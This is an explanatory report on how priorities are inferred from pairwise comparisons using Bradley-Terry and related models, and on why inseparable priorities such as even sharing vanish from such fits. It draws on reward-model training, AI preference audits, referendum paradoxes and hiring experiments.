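# Inferring an AI model's priorities from pairwise comparisons, when different priorities fit the same choices

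## What does it mean to infer priorities from pairwise comparisons?

A pairwise comparison is a question about which of two options is better. The statistics behind it date from the 1920s and have since been used to rank chess players, wines, typefaces and universities. Researchers now put such questions to AI models to learn what the models appear to value, and to people to learn how an automated system should behave. In both cases, they fit a statistical model to the answers and treat the fitted numbers as evidence of priorities. A priority is a standard, such as saving the most people or sharing benefits evenly, for ranking the ways a whole system might behave.

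*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) examines what is lost when priorities that concern a system as a whole are inferred from answers about single cases. Its smallest example is enough to introduce the terms.

### Two goods and two people

A system has two goods to give out, one at a time, and can give each to person a or person b. Both goods are worth the same to both people, and a person who receives nothing gets no benefit. In case 1 the system outputs the name of the person who gets good 1, and in case 2 it outputs the name of the person who gets good 2.

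A decision rule specifies what the system does in every case it may face. There are four rules here: aa gives both goods to a, bb gives both to b, ab gives the first good to a and the second to b, and ba does the reverse.

A local comparison is a question about only one case, such as "Should good 1 go to a or to b?", without specifying who receives good 2. This example has two local comparisons, one for each good, and four rules. With twenty goods, there would be twenty comparisons and 1,048,576 rules. Asking about cases is appealing because most people can answer twenty questions, while nobody can rank a million rules.

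### From choices to scores

The usual way to analyse such answers is a score model, which gives each output in each case one number and predicts choices from the differences between the numbers. In the Bradley-Terry model, the best known of the kind, the probability that a respondent chooses output y over output y′ in a given case is

P(y over y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V(y) − V(y′))))

where V is the score. Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 gives about 73%, a lead of 2 about 88%, and a lead of 3 about 95%.

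To infer scores from choices, an auditor uses the formula in reverse. Suppose the auditor asks a language model a hundred times, each time in a fresh conversation, who should receive good 1. Language models pick their words partly at random, so the answers can differ. The auditor counts 75 for a and 25 for b, which gives odds of 3 to 1. Under Bradley-Terry, the natural logarithm of the odds equals the difference between the scores, so V(a) − V(b) = ln 3, about 1.10. Putting 1.10 back into the formula gives the observed 75%.

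Only the difference between scores has meaning, because scores of 1.10 and 0 predict the same answers as 101.10 and 100. Analysts usually remove this ambiguity by making the scores sum to zero or by fixing one of them at zero (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*).

With two possible outputs, the difference in scores can always be set to match the observed frequency, unless the answers are unanimous. The model can fail to fit the answers when a third person, c, could also receive the good. If the respondent prefers b to c in 60 answers out of 100, b leads c by ln 1.5, about 0.41. Adding this to the lead of a over b puts a about 1.50 ahead of c, which predicts that a will beat c in 82% of answers. The respondent's actual answers may differ. Someone who usually prefers a to b, b to c and c to a has circular preferences, which no set of scores can reproduce.

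With many options, the frequencies for individual pairs rarely all fit one set of scores exactly, so analysts use maximum-likelihood fitting, which finds the scores that make the observed answers most probable. This fails if one option wins every time, because raising its score always makes the data slightly more probable, and the estimate grows without limit. A common fix is to penalize large scores. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) uses such a penalty in its Bradley-Terry fits to the choices of 20 language models, along with a term that accounts for any tendency to pick whichever option comes first.

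Thurstone's older model assumes that each comparison measures both options' strengths with normally distributed errors, and that the option with the higher measured strength wins. The probability of winning is therefore calculated from the normal distribution instead of the logistic formula. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) reports that in practice the two models usually give very similar fits, so little in what follows depends on the choice between them.

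To check a fit, analysts commonly set some answers aside, estimate the scores from the rest, and calculate the proportion of set-aside answers that the scores predict correctly. This proportion, called held-out accuracy, can be very high for language models. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, obtained a mean of 94.4% across seven models and four kinds of outcome. Held-out accuracy measures how well the scores predict answers to more questions of the same kind. It would be the same whatever produced the answers, as long as the answers were the same.

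### From scores to priorities, and from priorities to a rule

Suppose the respondent also answers 75 to 25 in favour of a for good 2. An analyst may want to do three things with these counts: reproduce the choices, explain them by priorities, and choose the rule that those priorities favour. These aims are easy to confuse.

Reproducing the choices takes one line. A score lead of 1.10 for a in each case does it.

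Explaining them requires a claim about why a has the lead. The respondent may put family first and a may be a relative, or may put need first and believe a to be the poorer of the two. Each of these is a rationalization: a set of priorities that reproduces the observed choices, whether or not it produced them. (A habit of naming the person listed first would produce the same counts if the question always listed a first, and involves no priority at all.)

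Flanigan and Si prove that every score model has a matching priority, which ranks whole decision rules by their total fitted score over all the cases. So whenever a score model fits, some priority fits too, and its existence is no evidence that the respondent holds it. The same issue has a longer history in economics, where representation theorems show that a utility function can represent any preference ordering that obeys certain axioms, with the chooser behaving as if to maximise a single number. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an extreme consequence that Armstrong and Mindermann identified. Behaviour alone, even with a bias towards simpler explanations, cannot rule out the hypothesis that people are working to frustrate their own preferences.

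Choosing a rule requires the priorities to have weights. Each priority gives every decision rule a number, the weights express how much each priority matters, and the weighted sum gives the rule its total:

U(F) = w₁u₁(F) + w₂u₂(F) + …

where F is a rule, u₁ and u₂ are the numbers that the priorities assign to it, and the weights add up to 1. The best rule is the rule with the highest total. The regret of any other rule is the amount by which its total falls short of the best, measured by the true priorities.

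A respondent might care mostly about sharing evenly, with weight 0.8, and a little about the benefit to person a, with weight 0.2. A rule scores 1 on even sharing if each person receives a good and 0 if someone goes without. Its score on benefit to person a is the fraction of the goods that person a receives.

| Rule | Even sharing | Benefit to a | Weighted total | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
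| ab | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| ba | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| bb | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

Rules ab and ba tie for best, but a designer who works from the fitted scores installs aa. In a score model, a rule's total is the sum of its scores in the separate cases, so the rule with the highest total takes the higher-scoring output in each case. Person a scores higher in both cases. Rule aa has a regret of 0.7, compared with 0.9 for the worst possible rule.

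The respondent favoured a in 75 of 100 answers, but the installed rule always favours a. Bradley-Terry treats the 25 answers for b as noise around a settled preference for a. It cannot represent them as a wish that b should sometimes get something.

The comparison is fair only if a respondent with the weights in the table could have answered 75 to 25 in both cases. This is possible, since Flanigan and Si prove that local comparisons can completely miss a priority such as even sharing.

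Flanigan and Si use the total, and regret with it, to measure how much a learning method has lost. They do not claim that the "best rule", the one with the highest total, is the one the person would most want, because adding up priorities assumes that the person accepts trading one against another, and some people do not. This report uses the total in the same limited way, which is enough for comparing rules.

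### Questioning people and questioning models

Most of these methods were developed for questioning people. Researchers have used local comparisons to learn who should receive a donated kidney, how to send donated food to food banks, whom an automated vehicle should spare in a collision, and which response a language model should give to a prompt. The last use is the most common commercially. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, as having two stages. First, annotators compare pairs of responses, and developers use maximum likelihood under the Bradley-Terry model to fit a reward function, which in effect scores every response. The developers then adjust the language model so that its responses earn a high reward, often with a penalty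 for drifting too far from the original model.

In the terms of the example, the prompt is the case, the response is the output, and the language model is the decision rule. There are far too many prompts to ask annotators about each one, so the reward function has to extend the scores to prompts that no annotator has seen. It is still a score model, because it rates one response to one prompt, and the rating does not depend on how the language model responds to other prompts.

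An audit reverses this arrangement and has the AI model make the choices. Wang and colleagues gave each model they tested 900 choices between questions to answer and 720 between occupational tasks to work on. They report the fitted scores on the Elo scale used in chess, where the lead of 1.10 from the example would be about 190 points. Zhou and Ackerman instead had models choose between outcomes in the world, such as numbers of lives saved in different countries, and fitted a Thurstone-type model. They warn that a ranking obtained this way does not show that the preferred outcomes motivate anything the model does.

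The designer and the auditor risk different mistakes. A designer who infers the wrong priorities builds the wrong rule, and the people subject to it bear the regret. An auditor examines a model that already has a decision rule of some kind, too large for anyone to write down, and uses the inferred priorities to predict or judge the model's behaviour in cases the audit didn't cover. If those priorities are wrong, the result is a wrong forecast or misplaced assurance.

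### Stated and revealed preferences

Audit reports often call their results "stated" or "revealed" preferences. The distinction comes from economics and marketing, where researchers found that what people say they prefer often differs from what they choose when they have to give something up. In this report, a stated preference is an answer that has no consequences for the respondent, and a revealed preference is inferred from a choice that does have consequences for them. A person who says that good 1 should go to b states a preference, and a person who owns the good and gives it to b reveals one.

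Research on language models uses the terms "stated" and "revealed" less consistently. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) call the principles a model gives in reply to general prompts "stated" and its decisions in concrete scenarios "revealed". Wang and colleagues object that the scenarios were hypothetical, such as a runaway trolley that the model had no reason to think it controlled, so nothing followed from the decision. In their own experiment, the models had to carry out the task they chose. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues class direct comparisons between options as stated preferences, which would cover most of the data behind reward functions. The same experiment can therefore get either label depending on who describes it, so it is safer to look at what the respondent had to do after answering.

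The objection is a good one about evidence, because a choice is harder to dismiss as talk when the model then does the task it chose. It is much less clear whether a language model gives something up by doing a task, as a person does by parting with money. Real consequences also don't change the form of the question. The owner who really gives good 1 to b has still decided only one case, and an observer who saw only that would not know whether the owner favours b or had already promised good 2 to a.

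## How can different priorities agree on every comparison and favour different rules?

A question about good 1 alone doesn't specify who gets good 2, but the respondent still has to answer. Any theory of what such answers reveal must therefore explain how someone with priorities about a whole system decides a single case. Flanigan and Si give an explanation in three steps.

### From priorities to an answer

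The first step compares two complete rules. Start with a background rule, which settles what the system does in every other case. Put one output into the case in question, then the other, and leave everything else alone. A priority's gain from choosing y over y′ is the difference between the numbers it gives to the two resulting rules:

gain = u − u

Suppose the question is who gets good 1, and the background gives good 2 to b. Choosing a produces rule ab, which scores 1 on even sharing, and choosing b produces rule bb, which scores 0, so the gain from choosing a is 1. If the background gives good 2 to a instead, the choice is between aa, which scores 0, and ba, which scores 1, so the gain from choosing a is −1.

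The second step combines the gains from all the backgrounds into one number for each priority. The simplest way is to average them, so gains of 1 and −1 combine to 0. Flanigan and Si's main results require only that the method ignores the order of the gains, so that no background counts for more than another, and that it returns the common value when all the gains are equal. Taking the largest gain also meets these conditions.

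The third step weighs the priorities against each other. For each output, the respondent multiplies the combined gain of each priority that favours it by that priority's weight, then adds up the results. The difference between the two sums is the lead of one output over the other. In the Bradley-Terry formula, β × lead replaces the difference in scores, where β measures how closely the answers follow the lead. As β increases from a small value to a large one, the respondent goes from choosing almost at random to almost always picking the output that is ahead.

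The order of the last two steps is also an assumption. Flanigan and Si defend it by arguing that weighing the priorities first would take more effort, because a respondent would have to keep a separate total for every background rule. This defence is a little odd, since nobody works through half a million backgrounds in either order before answering a question about one of twenty goods. With plain averaging, the order doesn't affect the lead. The account is easier to accept as a statement of which considerations can affect an answer than as a description of how anyone thinks.

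### Separable and inseparable priorities

A priority is separable if, in every question, its gain is the same against every background rule. Benefit to person a is separable because giving good 1 to a raises a's fraction of the goods by 0.5 whether good 2 goes to b (from 0 to 0.5) or to a (from 0.5 to 1). Saving the larger group in a runaway-trolley case is also separable, because the sizes of the two groups do not depend on what happens at other junctions.

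A priority is inseparable if its gain is positive against some backgrounds and negative against others. It is perfectly inseparable if the gain is a fixed amount δ against half of the backgrounds and −δ against the other half. In the two-goods example, the priority on even sharing is perfectly inseparable, with δ equal to 1.

Some priorities are neither separable nor inseparable. A respondent may always want to help a, but more so when a has nothing. The gain from helping a never changes sign, which rules out inseparability, but its size depends on the background, which rules out separability.

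Flanigan and Si call even sharing egalitarianism, and define it by the benefit of whoever receives least in the long run. They prove that it is inseparable in every question when there are at least three people and every pair of them competes for every good. Suppose a question is between a and b, and the background gives a nothing and everyone else at least one good. Even sharing then favours a, who would otherwise end up with nothing. If the background instead gives b nothing and everyone else at least one good, even sharing favours b. The proof relies on cases in which a choice can affect the worst-off person. If the system chooses between groups, and the worst-off person is in both groups whenever they are in either, every answer helps that person equally.

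Proportionality, the aim that each group should receive a set share, is also perfectly inseparable when its score is minus the sum of the squared gaps between actual and target shares. If a and b should each get half, rules ab and ba score 0, while aa and bb score −0.5. Giving good 1 to a rather than b therefore raises the score by 0.5 if b has good 2 and lowers it by 0.5 if a has good 2.

Equal treatment requires a system to treat people alike if they differ only in a protected characteristic such as sex or ethnicity. It doesn't depend on how much anyone receives. Suppose two applicants have identical records but differ in ethnicity, and each competes with a third applicant, b, for a place. A rule satisfies equal treatment if both applicants beat b or both lose to b. Choosing the first applicant over b therefore satisfies equal treatment if the rule also chooses the second over b, and violates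 it if the rule rejects the second. Half of the backgrounds (the rule's possible choices in the other cases) favour choosing the first applicant, and half favour choosing b. A single comparison between the first applicant and b therefore cannot show whether the respondent cares about equal treatment, even if they care about it a great deal.

### Why score models have no place for inseparable priorities

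The priority that matches a score model is a rule's total score, which is separable. Flanigan and Si also prove the converse, that if all of a respondent's priorities are separable and the respondent is never undecided, some score model reproduces the answers exactly.

To construct the scores, we choose any one background rule. For each output in each case, we substitute that output into the background rule, leave the rest unchanged, and record the weighted total of the priorities as the output's score. The difference between two outputs' scores is the sum of the weighted gains, which is the same for any background because the priorities are separable. The score difference therefore equals the respondent's lead in every question.

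The two also agree on the best rule. Changing one case at a time can turn the chosen background into any rule. Each change adds as much to the total as it would have added alone, so the difference between any two rules' totals equals the difference between their summed scores.

This makes score models reliable for respondents with separable priorities. It also means that anyone who fits Bradley-Terry and installs the resulting rule has assumed separability, even if unintentionally. The fitted scores cannot represent the condition that b should get one good only if a gets the other.

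### The equality-and-family example

Suppose person a is the respondent's relative. The respondent puts a weight of 0.9 on sharing evenly and 0.1 on benefiting a (the family priority). The gains from giving good 1 to a are as follows.

| Background | Even sharing | Benefit to a |
|---|---|---|
| Good 2 goes to b | 1 | 0.5 |
| Good 2 goes to a | −1 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average times weight | 0 | 0.05 |

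The lead of a over b is 0.05, and all of it comes from the family priority. The calculation is the same for good 2. If β is about 22, the respondent names a in 75% of answers to each question.

A second respondent cares only about family. For this respondent, a leads by 0.5, and with a β of about 2.2 the respondent also names a in 75% of answers to each question. This example has no other local comparisons, so the two respondents agree on every possible question of this form.

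The second respondent's best rule is aa. The first respondent's best rules are ab and ba, each with a total of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. For the first respondent, aa has a total of 0.10 and bb has a total of 0. A designer who fits scores to the answers installs aa for both respondents. The first respondent's regret is then 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85, close to the 0.95 regret under bb, the worst possible rule.

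The result is worse the more the respondent cares about equality. If the family priority has weight ε, the regret of aa is 1 − 3ε/2, and the regret of bb is 1 − ε/2. (The main text of Flanigan and Si's paper gives 1 − ε for bb, but its appendix has the correct figure.) Both regrets approach 1 as ε approaches zero. aa would be the best rule only if ε exceeded two thirds, and the respondent gives the same answers whether or not it does.

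### Why the answers carry no trace of the missing priority

The example is an instance of a general theorem. If we delete the perfectly inseparable priorities from any weighted set and scale up the remaining weights until they add to 1, the reduced set predicts the same answers to every local comparison as the original set, provided β is free to adjust.

1. Take a question between y and y′ and a perfectly inseparable priority. Its gains from choosing y over y′ form a list, half of which are δ and half −δ.
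2. Now ask the question the other way round. Every gain changes sign. The new list also has δ in one half and −δ in the other, so it contains the same numbers in a different order.
3. The method of combining gains ignores order, so it returns the same number for both lists.
4. The priority therefore adds equal amounts to the case for y and the case for y′. When the respondent takes the difference, these amounts cancel.
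5. The other priorities keep their weights relative to each other. If their weights added to c before the deletion, scaling them up multiplies every lead by 1/c. Multiplying β by c undoes this exactly.
6. Repeat for each perfectly inseparable priority.

In the example c is 0.1, so β falls from 22 to 2.2. The method of combining gains changes the amounts that cancel, but not the lead. If the respondent takes the largest gain instead of the average, even sharing adds 0.9 to both the case for a and the case for b. The family priority adds 0.05 to the case for a, so a still leads by 0.05.

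The erasure result is that, when the remaining priorities are all separable, standard methods such as maximum likelihood will return a score model that fits the answers perfectly but omits the perfectly inseparable priorities.

A cleverer method of analysis would not help. Suppose an analyst knows that the respondent holds both priorities, knows the exact formula for each, and has unlimited answers. The only unknowns are β and the weight w on even sharing. The answers to both questions depend on β × (1 − w) × 0.5, and nothing else. For any w below 1, some value of β gives the observed frequencies. The weight is therefore not identifiable from local comparisons. (If w is exactly 1, the answers split evenly, and the analyst can at least rule out every other value.)

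An analyst who knew β from some other source could work out the weight from the frequencies. With β at 2.2, a weight of 0.9 on even sharing would lower the share of answers for a from 75% to about 53%. Without knowing β, the analyst can't distinguish a respondent who cares little about the difference between a and b but answers carefully from one who cares a great deal but answers carelessly. Asking about other matters doesn't help, because a weight of 0.9 on even sharing shrinks the leads from all the other priorities by the same factor.

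Perfect inseparability often follows from impartiality, in large examples as well as small ones. Every background has a mirror image in which a and b have swapped places. If a priority ranks a rule and its mirror image equally, then whatever a gains against one background, b gains against the mirror image, and the two cancel. This requires only that a and b compete in the same sorts of cases and benefit equally from the goods. With twenty equal goods, the even-sharing priority favours a whenever a has nine or fewer of the other nineteen, which is true of exactly half of the 524,288 possible backgrounds. With an odd number of goods, the gain is sometimes zero, but the positive and negative gains still match, which is all that step 2 of the proof requires.

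The cancellation is exact only when the symmetry is exact. If the respondent thinks *a* should have slightly more than half, proportionality leaves a small lead for *a*. Under a score model, that lead wrongly implies that the respondent wants to give *a* everything.

### What the respondent assumes about the other cases

The theorem assumes that respondents treat all backgrounds alike. Flanigan and Si introduce this as a regularity condition and do not test it on people or language models. It is a strong condition, because a respondent asked "Should good 1 go to a or to b?" may well picture the current situation and work out whether a or b is behind.

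In the table, the weights stay at 0.9 and 0.1, and only the respondent's assumptions change. The leads are for a over b, so a negative lead means b is ahead.

| Assumed background | Lead on good 1 | Lead on good 2 | Fitted rule | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All backgrounds alike | 0.05 | 0.05 | aa | 0.85 |
| a now gets both goods | −0.85 | −0.85 | bb | 0.95 |
| b now gets both goods | 0.95 | 0.95 | aa | 0.85 |
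| a gets good 1, b gets good 2 | 0.95 | −0.85 | ab | 0 |
| b gets good 1, a gets good 2 | −0.85 | 0.95 | ba | 0 |

When the respondent pictures the status quo, the priority on sharing evenly no longer cancels out and instead dominates every answer. This helps the designer only if the status quo is already fair, in which case the fitted rule reproduces it. In the second row, the respondent sees that *a* holds everything and answers *b* each time to correct this. Either correction alone would have produced a fair outcome, but the designer applies both and gets the worst rule available.

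Even a slight expectation about the status quo can change the answers. If the respondent averages over backgrounds but thinks there is a 53% chance that good 2 goes to a, b takes the lead on good 1. Exact cancellation is fragile when equal sharing carries so much weight. Flanigan and Si's non-identification result holds for respondents who treat backgrounds alike, but an analyst who knew that the respondent pictured rule ab could recover the weights, because β drops out of the ratio between the two leads.

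Without that knowledge, the analyst can't tell why a respondent answers b to both questions. The respondent may want equality and believe that a has everything, or may simply prefer b. A score model fits the answers perfectly in either case.

The result is different if the respondent assumes an even-handed background. Suppose there are 21 goods, and the respondent assumes that a and b each get ten of the other twenty. The smaller total is then ten whether the last good goes to a or b, so the gain is zero and even sharing has no effect on the answer. The family priority determines the answer to all 21 questions, and the fitted rule gives everything to a. So the theorem's conclusion still holds if respondents assume that the system is fair overall, as many designers probably hope they will.

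### Voters with inseparable preferences

Political scientists studied this problem long before it came up with language models, because voters in a referendum with several proposals have to answer each one separately. They call a voter's preferences separable if her preference on one issue never reverses depending on the outcome of another, and nonseparable if it can. (Someone who always wants to help a, but more so when a has nothing, has separable preferences in this sense.) *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas* (2023) gives the example of a voter who wants ham on a pizza only if it already has pineapple. While the result of the pineapple vote is unknown, there is no principled way to decide how she should vote on ham.

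The formal test for separability is close to the first step of Flanigan and Si's account. *Cubic Preferences and the Character Admissibility Problem* (2018) describes fixing each possible outcome of the other ballot questions in turn and checking whether the voter's preference stays the same. Those outcomes play the same role as background rules. Voters cannot check them all in the booth, and *The Voter Basis and the Admissibility of Tree Characters* (2018) observes that simultaneous proposals force them to guess how the rest of the vote will go.

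Suppose three voters are deciding whether their town should build a pool, a library and a park. The town can afford any two, but building all three would bankrupt it, which every voter thinks is the worst outcome. One voter most wants the pool and library, another the pool and park, and the third the library and park. If each votes for the two projects they want most, every project gets two votes out of three, so the town builds all three and goes bankrupt.

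No ballot contained the winning combination. *The paradox of multiple elections* (Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour, 1998) shows that with three propositions, the winning combination can be the one that received the fewest votes of all eight. This can happen even when preferences are separable, but strict separable preferences do rule out a result that everyone likes least. A voter with such preferences has a worst combination that is the opposite of their favourite on every issue, so voters who shared a worst combination would also share a favourite, and that favourite would win. *A problem with referendums* finds that with nonseparable preferences, the result can be every voter's least preferred combination, and that voting on the issues in sequence prevents this. If the town voted in sequence, the voters would know that the pool and library had passed before they voted on the park.

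The referendum has several voters and the two-goods example has one respondent, but both go wrong for the same reason. Someone asks about each case separately, takes the favoured output in each, and never asks anyone about the combination.

In practice, how often people have nonseparable preferences matters more than the paradoxes do. *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles* holds that voters' preferences are separable more often than not, even on related issues such as abortion access and welfare for families with children. For *A Theory of Nonseparable Preferences in Survey Responses*, Lacy (2001) surveyed a random sample of Franklin County, Ohio, residents by telephone and found that much of the public had nonseparable preferences on a wide range of issues. Both can be true, since a person may hold most opinions independently and still tie a few together. Neither finding carries over to questions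 about dividing goods, where it is natural to care about the overall division.

Lacy's model also predicts that people with nonseparable preferences will answer differently when the order of the questions changes, and over time as their view of the status quo changes. *Nonseparable Preferences, Measurement Error, and Unstable Survey Responses* (2001) reports two survey experiments on question order. Nonseparable preferences explained the changes in people's answers, while their political knowledge, party and ideology did not. A respondent who treated all backgrounds alike would have no reason to answer differently in a different order. A natural reading is that an earlier question puts one particular background in the respondent's mind. An auditor can remove the influence of earlier questions by putting each question to a language model in a fresh conversation, but the wording of the question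 can still suggest a background.

### Choosing one person at a time

Voters who want both men and women on a committee face the ham-and-pineapple problem, because the right choice for one seat depends on who fills the others. Employers can face it when they hire. *The Isolated Choice Effect and Its Implications for Gender Diversity in Organizations* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2020) compared people who made a single hire with people who made several hires together. In the first experiment, 500 participants imagined hiring for a technology company. Some filled one job and others filled five, from the same candidates. Women received 7.4% of the jobs when participants filled one, and 18.0% when they filled five.

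The gap persisted when the choice had consequences. Participants helped pick a team for a real business competition, with a bonus if the team won. They chose the one woman among the candidates for team leader 20.6% of the time when they picked only the leader, and 45.7% of the time when they picked the whole team.

To test whether people like women candidates more when they choose in bulk, Chang and colleagues switched the genders of all the candidates, so that most were women. Participants who made a single choice then picked fewer men. They underweighted the gender mix, which is a property of the group. A score model fitted to the single choices would have given low scores to women in the original version and to men in the switched one.

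These participants do not seem to have averaged over backgrounds or pictured a likely one. The rest of a technology company's staff would probably be mostly men, so anyone who pictured that and cared about the gender mix had a reason to pick the woman. Chang and colleagues' explanation is that people think less about diversity when they choose one person. Participants rated afterwards how much they had considered diversity, on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who made one hire averaged 3.32, and those who made several averaged 4.03.

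Exley and Kessler (2024), in *Equity Concerns Are Narrowly Framed*, found something similar with money. People sometimes tried to make one component of a payment fair and ignored the overall division, even when the components were only tokens worth one and two cents. Such a narrow concern has no effect on a question about a single good that cannot be split, because neither answer shares the good evenly. The respondent's wish for equality then does not show in the data, as in Flanigan and Si's account, but the cause is inattention rather than cancellation.

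The two explanations make different predictions about what happens when the question describes the rest of the group. If equality is missing only because the background is unspecified or out of mind, describing the background should bring it back. In a further experiment, Chang and colleagues told some participants that 48% of the organization's employees were women, and others that 19% were. With 48%, people who made one choice again picked a less mixed group than people who made several. With 19%, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but this doesn't show that it vanished, and the low figure may also have hinted at what the experimenters wanted. In another experiment, telling participants that the company valued diversity closed the gap without describing the staff. Women made up 36.5% of single choices and 37.1% of sets.

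## Would more data or a better fit reveal the mistake?

When a priority's gains cancel exactly, the answers contain no information about it. A priority that leans slightly towards one person does affect the answers, but Flanigan and Si give an example in which neither more data nor a careful check of the fit reveals it.

### A priority that leaves a trace

In the earlier example with two goods, the respondent now has a single priority, proportionality, with target shares of 0.6 for a and 0.4 for b. The score is again minus the sum of the squared gaps between actual and target shares, or −2(p − 0.6)² if a receives a fraction p of the goods.

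| Rule | a's share | Score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab or ba | 0.5 | −0.02 | 0 |
| aa | 1 | −0.32 | 0.30 |
| bb | 0 | −0.72 | 0.70 |

Nobody can receive exactly 0.6 of two indivisible goods, and one good each comes closest.

The respondent is now asked who should get good 1. If b gets good 2, giving good 1 to a instead of b changes the rule from bb to ab and gains 0.70. If a gets good 2, it changes the rule from ba to aa and loses 0.30. Choosing a gains 0.20 on average, and the same holds for good 2. With a β of about 5.5, the respondent names a in 75% of answers to each question.

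A score model fits these answers perfectly, with a lead of 1.10 for a in each case, and recommends aa. The respondent does lean towards a, but only slightly, and from an even split. The score model can't represent an even split as the starting point, so it recommends giving both goods to a.

The mistake gets worse as a's target share gets closer to 1/2. If the target is 1/2 + ε, the average lead is 2ε and the regret of aa is 1/2 − 2ε. The rule aa is best only when the target is above 0.75, halfway between the share a has with one of the two goods (0.5) and with both (1). More goods don't help either. With twenty goods and a target of 0.6, a still leads on every question (by 0.02), and the fitted rule gives a all twenty, although twelve would meet the target exactly.

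The result depends on how the respondent combines the gains, and Flanigan and Si's appendix adds a condition that the erasure theorem did not need. If a list of gains balances exactly around zero, raising every gain by the same amount must make the combined gain positive. In the example, raising gains of 0.50 and −0.50 by 0.20 gives 0.70 and −0.30. Averaging the gains or taking the largest meets the condition, but taking the smallest does not, because the result is −0.30.

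The appendix then calculates the case for b by reversing the sign of the combined gain, which is correct for averaging but not for the largest gain. Under the paper's own definition, the respondent reverses the question, which makes the gains −0.70 and 0.30, and takes the largest. The case for a is then 0.70 and the case for b is 0.30, so a leads by 0.40. This changes the number but not the conclusion. A respondent who takes the smallest gain finds −0.30 for a and −0.70 for b, so the priority favours neither and the answers split evenly. The score model then rates all four rules equally, including bb.

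### Unlimited answers to the same questions

Flanigan and Si prove their results for an analyst who has asked every local comparison infinitely often, so the observed frequencies equal the respondent's true choice probabilities and there is no sampling error. If a hundred answers split 75 to 25, the 95% confidence interval for a's lead is about 0.65 to 1.55. With ten thousand answers in the same proportion, it narrows to between 1.05 and 1.14. The extra answers make the estimate more precise, but a was already clearly ahead, and the designer still installs aa.

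Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, make precise what the extra data buys. If some Bradley-Terry model matches the respondent's choice probabilities, the fit converges to those probabilities. This is a guarantee about how the respondent will answer, and it covers only pairs of the kind that appear in the data. Several sets of priorities can lie behind one set of probabilities, as these three do:

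| Priorities | Lead of a | β for 75% | Best rules | Regret of aa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to a only | 0.50 | 2.2 | aa | 0 |
| Proportionality, 0.6 to 0.4 | 0.20 | 5.5 | ab, ba | 0.30 |
| Even sharing 0.9, benefit to a 0.1 | 0.05 | 22 | ab, ba | 0.85 |

Held-out accuracy cannot separate the three, because they all predict a 75% chance of a on every question. If the respondent with the proportionality priority had a β of 15, they would name a about 95% of the time and held-out accuracy would rise to 95%, but the regret of aa would still be 0.30. So high accuracy figures for language models are not evidence against this kind of error.

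Accuracy is an imperfect guide to regret even in more ordinary cases. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) used comparisons from RewardBench, a public benchmark, and found that reward models' accuracy was related to their regret, but that regret varied considerably among models with similar accuracy. Those models made mistakes on the test, whereas in the proportionality example no model could predict the answers better than the score model does.

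Telling the analyst that the respondent cares about proportionality would help, but only partly. The answers show that a's target is above one half but not by how much, because a target of 0.8 with a β of about 1.8 also produces 75%. The best rule for a target of 0.8 is aa, so the analyst would need to know the target as well as the kind of priority.

### Why refitting always gives the same rule

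An analyst who distrusts a fit will often try another, with a different penalty, starting point or set of features. When the fits are perfect, they have to recommend the same rule, so their agreement doesn't show that the recommendation is robust. Flanigan and Si prove that any two separable models that give the same answers to every local comparison, up to a change in β, have the same best rules.

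The proof is short. Let V and V′ be the score functions of the two models.

1. Both models predict the same probability for each question. Since the probability rises strictly with β times the lead, β times the lead must also be the same in both.
2. Every score difference in V′ is therefore the matching difference in V multiplied by one positive constant c, and c is the same in every case.
3. Within a case, each score in V′ equals c times the score in V plus a number that depends on the case but not on the output.
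4. A rule's total under V′ is therefore c times its total under V, plus a number that is the same for every rule. Both totals put the rules in the same order.

For instance, one model might score a at 1.10 and b at 0 for both goods. Another, with β halved, might score a at 102.20 and b at 100 for good 1, and a at 2.20 and b at 0 for good 2. Both models still rank aa first, then ab and ba tied, then bb. The lemma also holds if the designer chooses from a shortlist of rules instead of from every possible rule.

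When every rule is available, fitting a score model is almost unnecessary. The model's best rule picks the highest-scoring output in each case. If the fit is perfect, that output beats each of the others more than half the time, so the designer could identify it directly from the comparison counts.

The lemma is useful to an analyst who already has good reason to think the respondent's priorities are separable, because it then doesn't matter which perfect fit the software returns. But the lemma gives no reason to think the priorities are separable. The proportionality priority also fits the answers perfectly and has different best rules, but refitting within the separable class will never find it. With limited data the refits may disagree, and the analyst can learn about sampling error from the disagreement. As data accumulates the disagreement fades, which can make the analyst more confident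 in the class even though nothing has tested it.

### When a score model does not fit

Flanigan and Si note that inseparable priorities sometimes produce answers that no score model can match, even with unlimited data. Whether an analyst could notice this mismatch depends first on which comparisons the audit includes.

In *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, Singh and Davidov (2026) study this problem for comparisons that yield a numerical margin and discuss how to extend their tests to simple choices. Misfit means that, for some three options a, b and c, a's lead over b plus b's lead over c does not equal a's lead over c. Their tests can detect this only if the data include all three comparisons among those options. If the comparisons form a tree, with no closed loops, the tests have no power.

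A case with only two outputs has one comparison and no loops. The score model was therefore guaranteed to fit the proportionality example perfectly, so that fit is not evidence for the model. An audit that compares many options with one another can test the model. Three options have three leads but only two free scores, which leaves one check. Ten options, all compared in pairs, have 45 leads and nine free scores, which leaves 36 checks.

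Passing these checks doesn't show that the priorities are separable either. A respondent who averages over backgrounds will always fit a score model, whatever their priorities. If we score each option by its average weighted total across backgrounds, the average gain from choosing y over y′ is the score of y minus the score of y′, so these scores reproduce every lead exactly.

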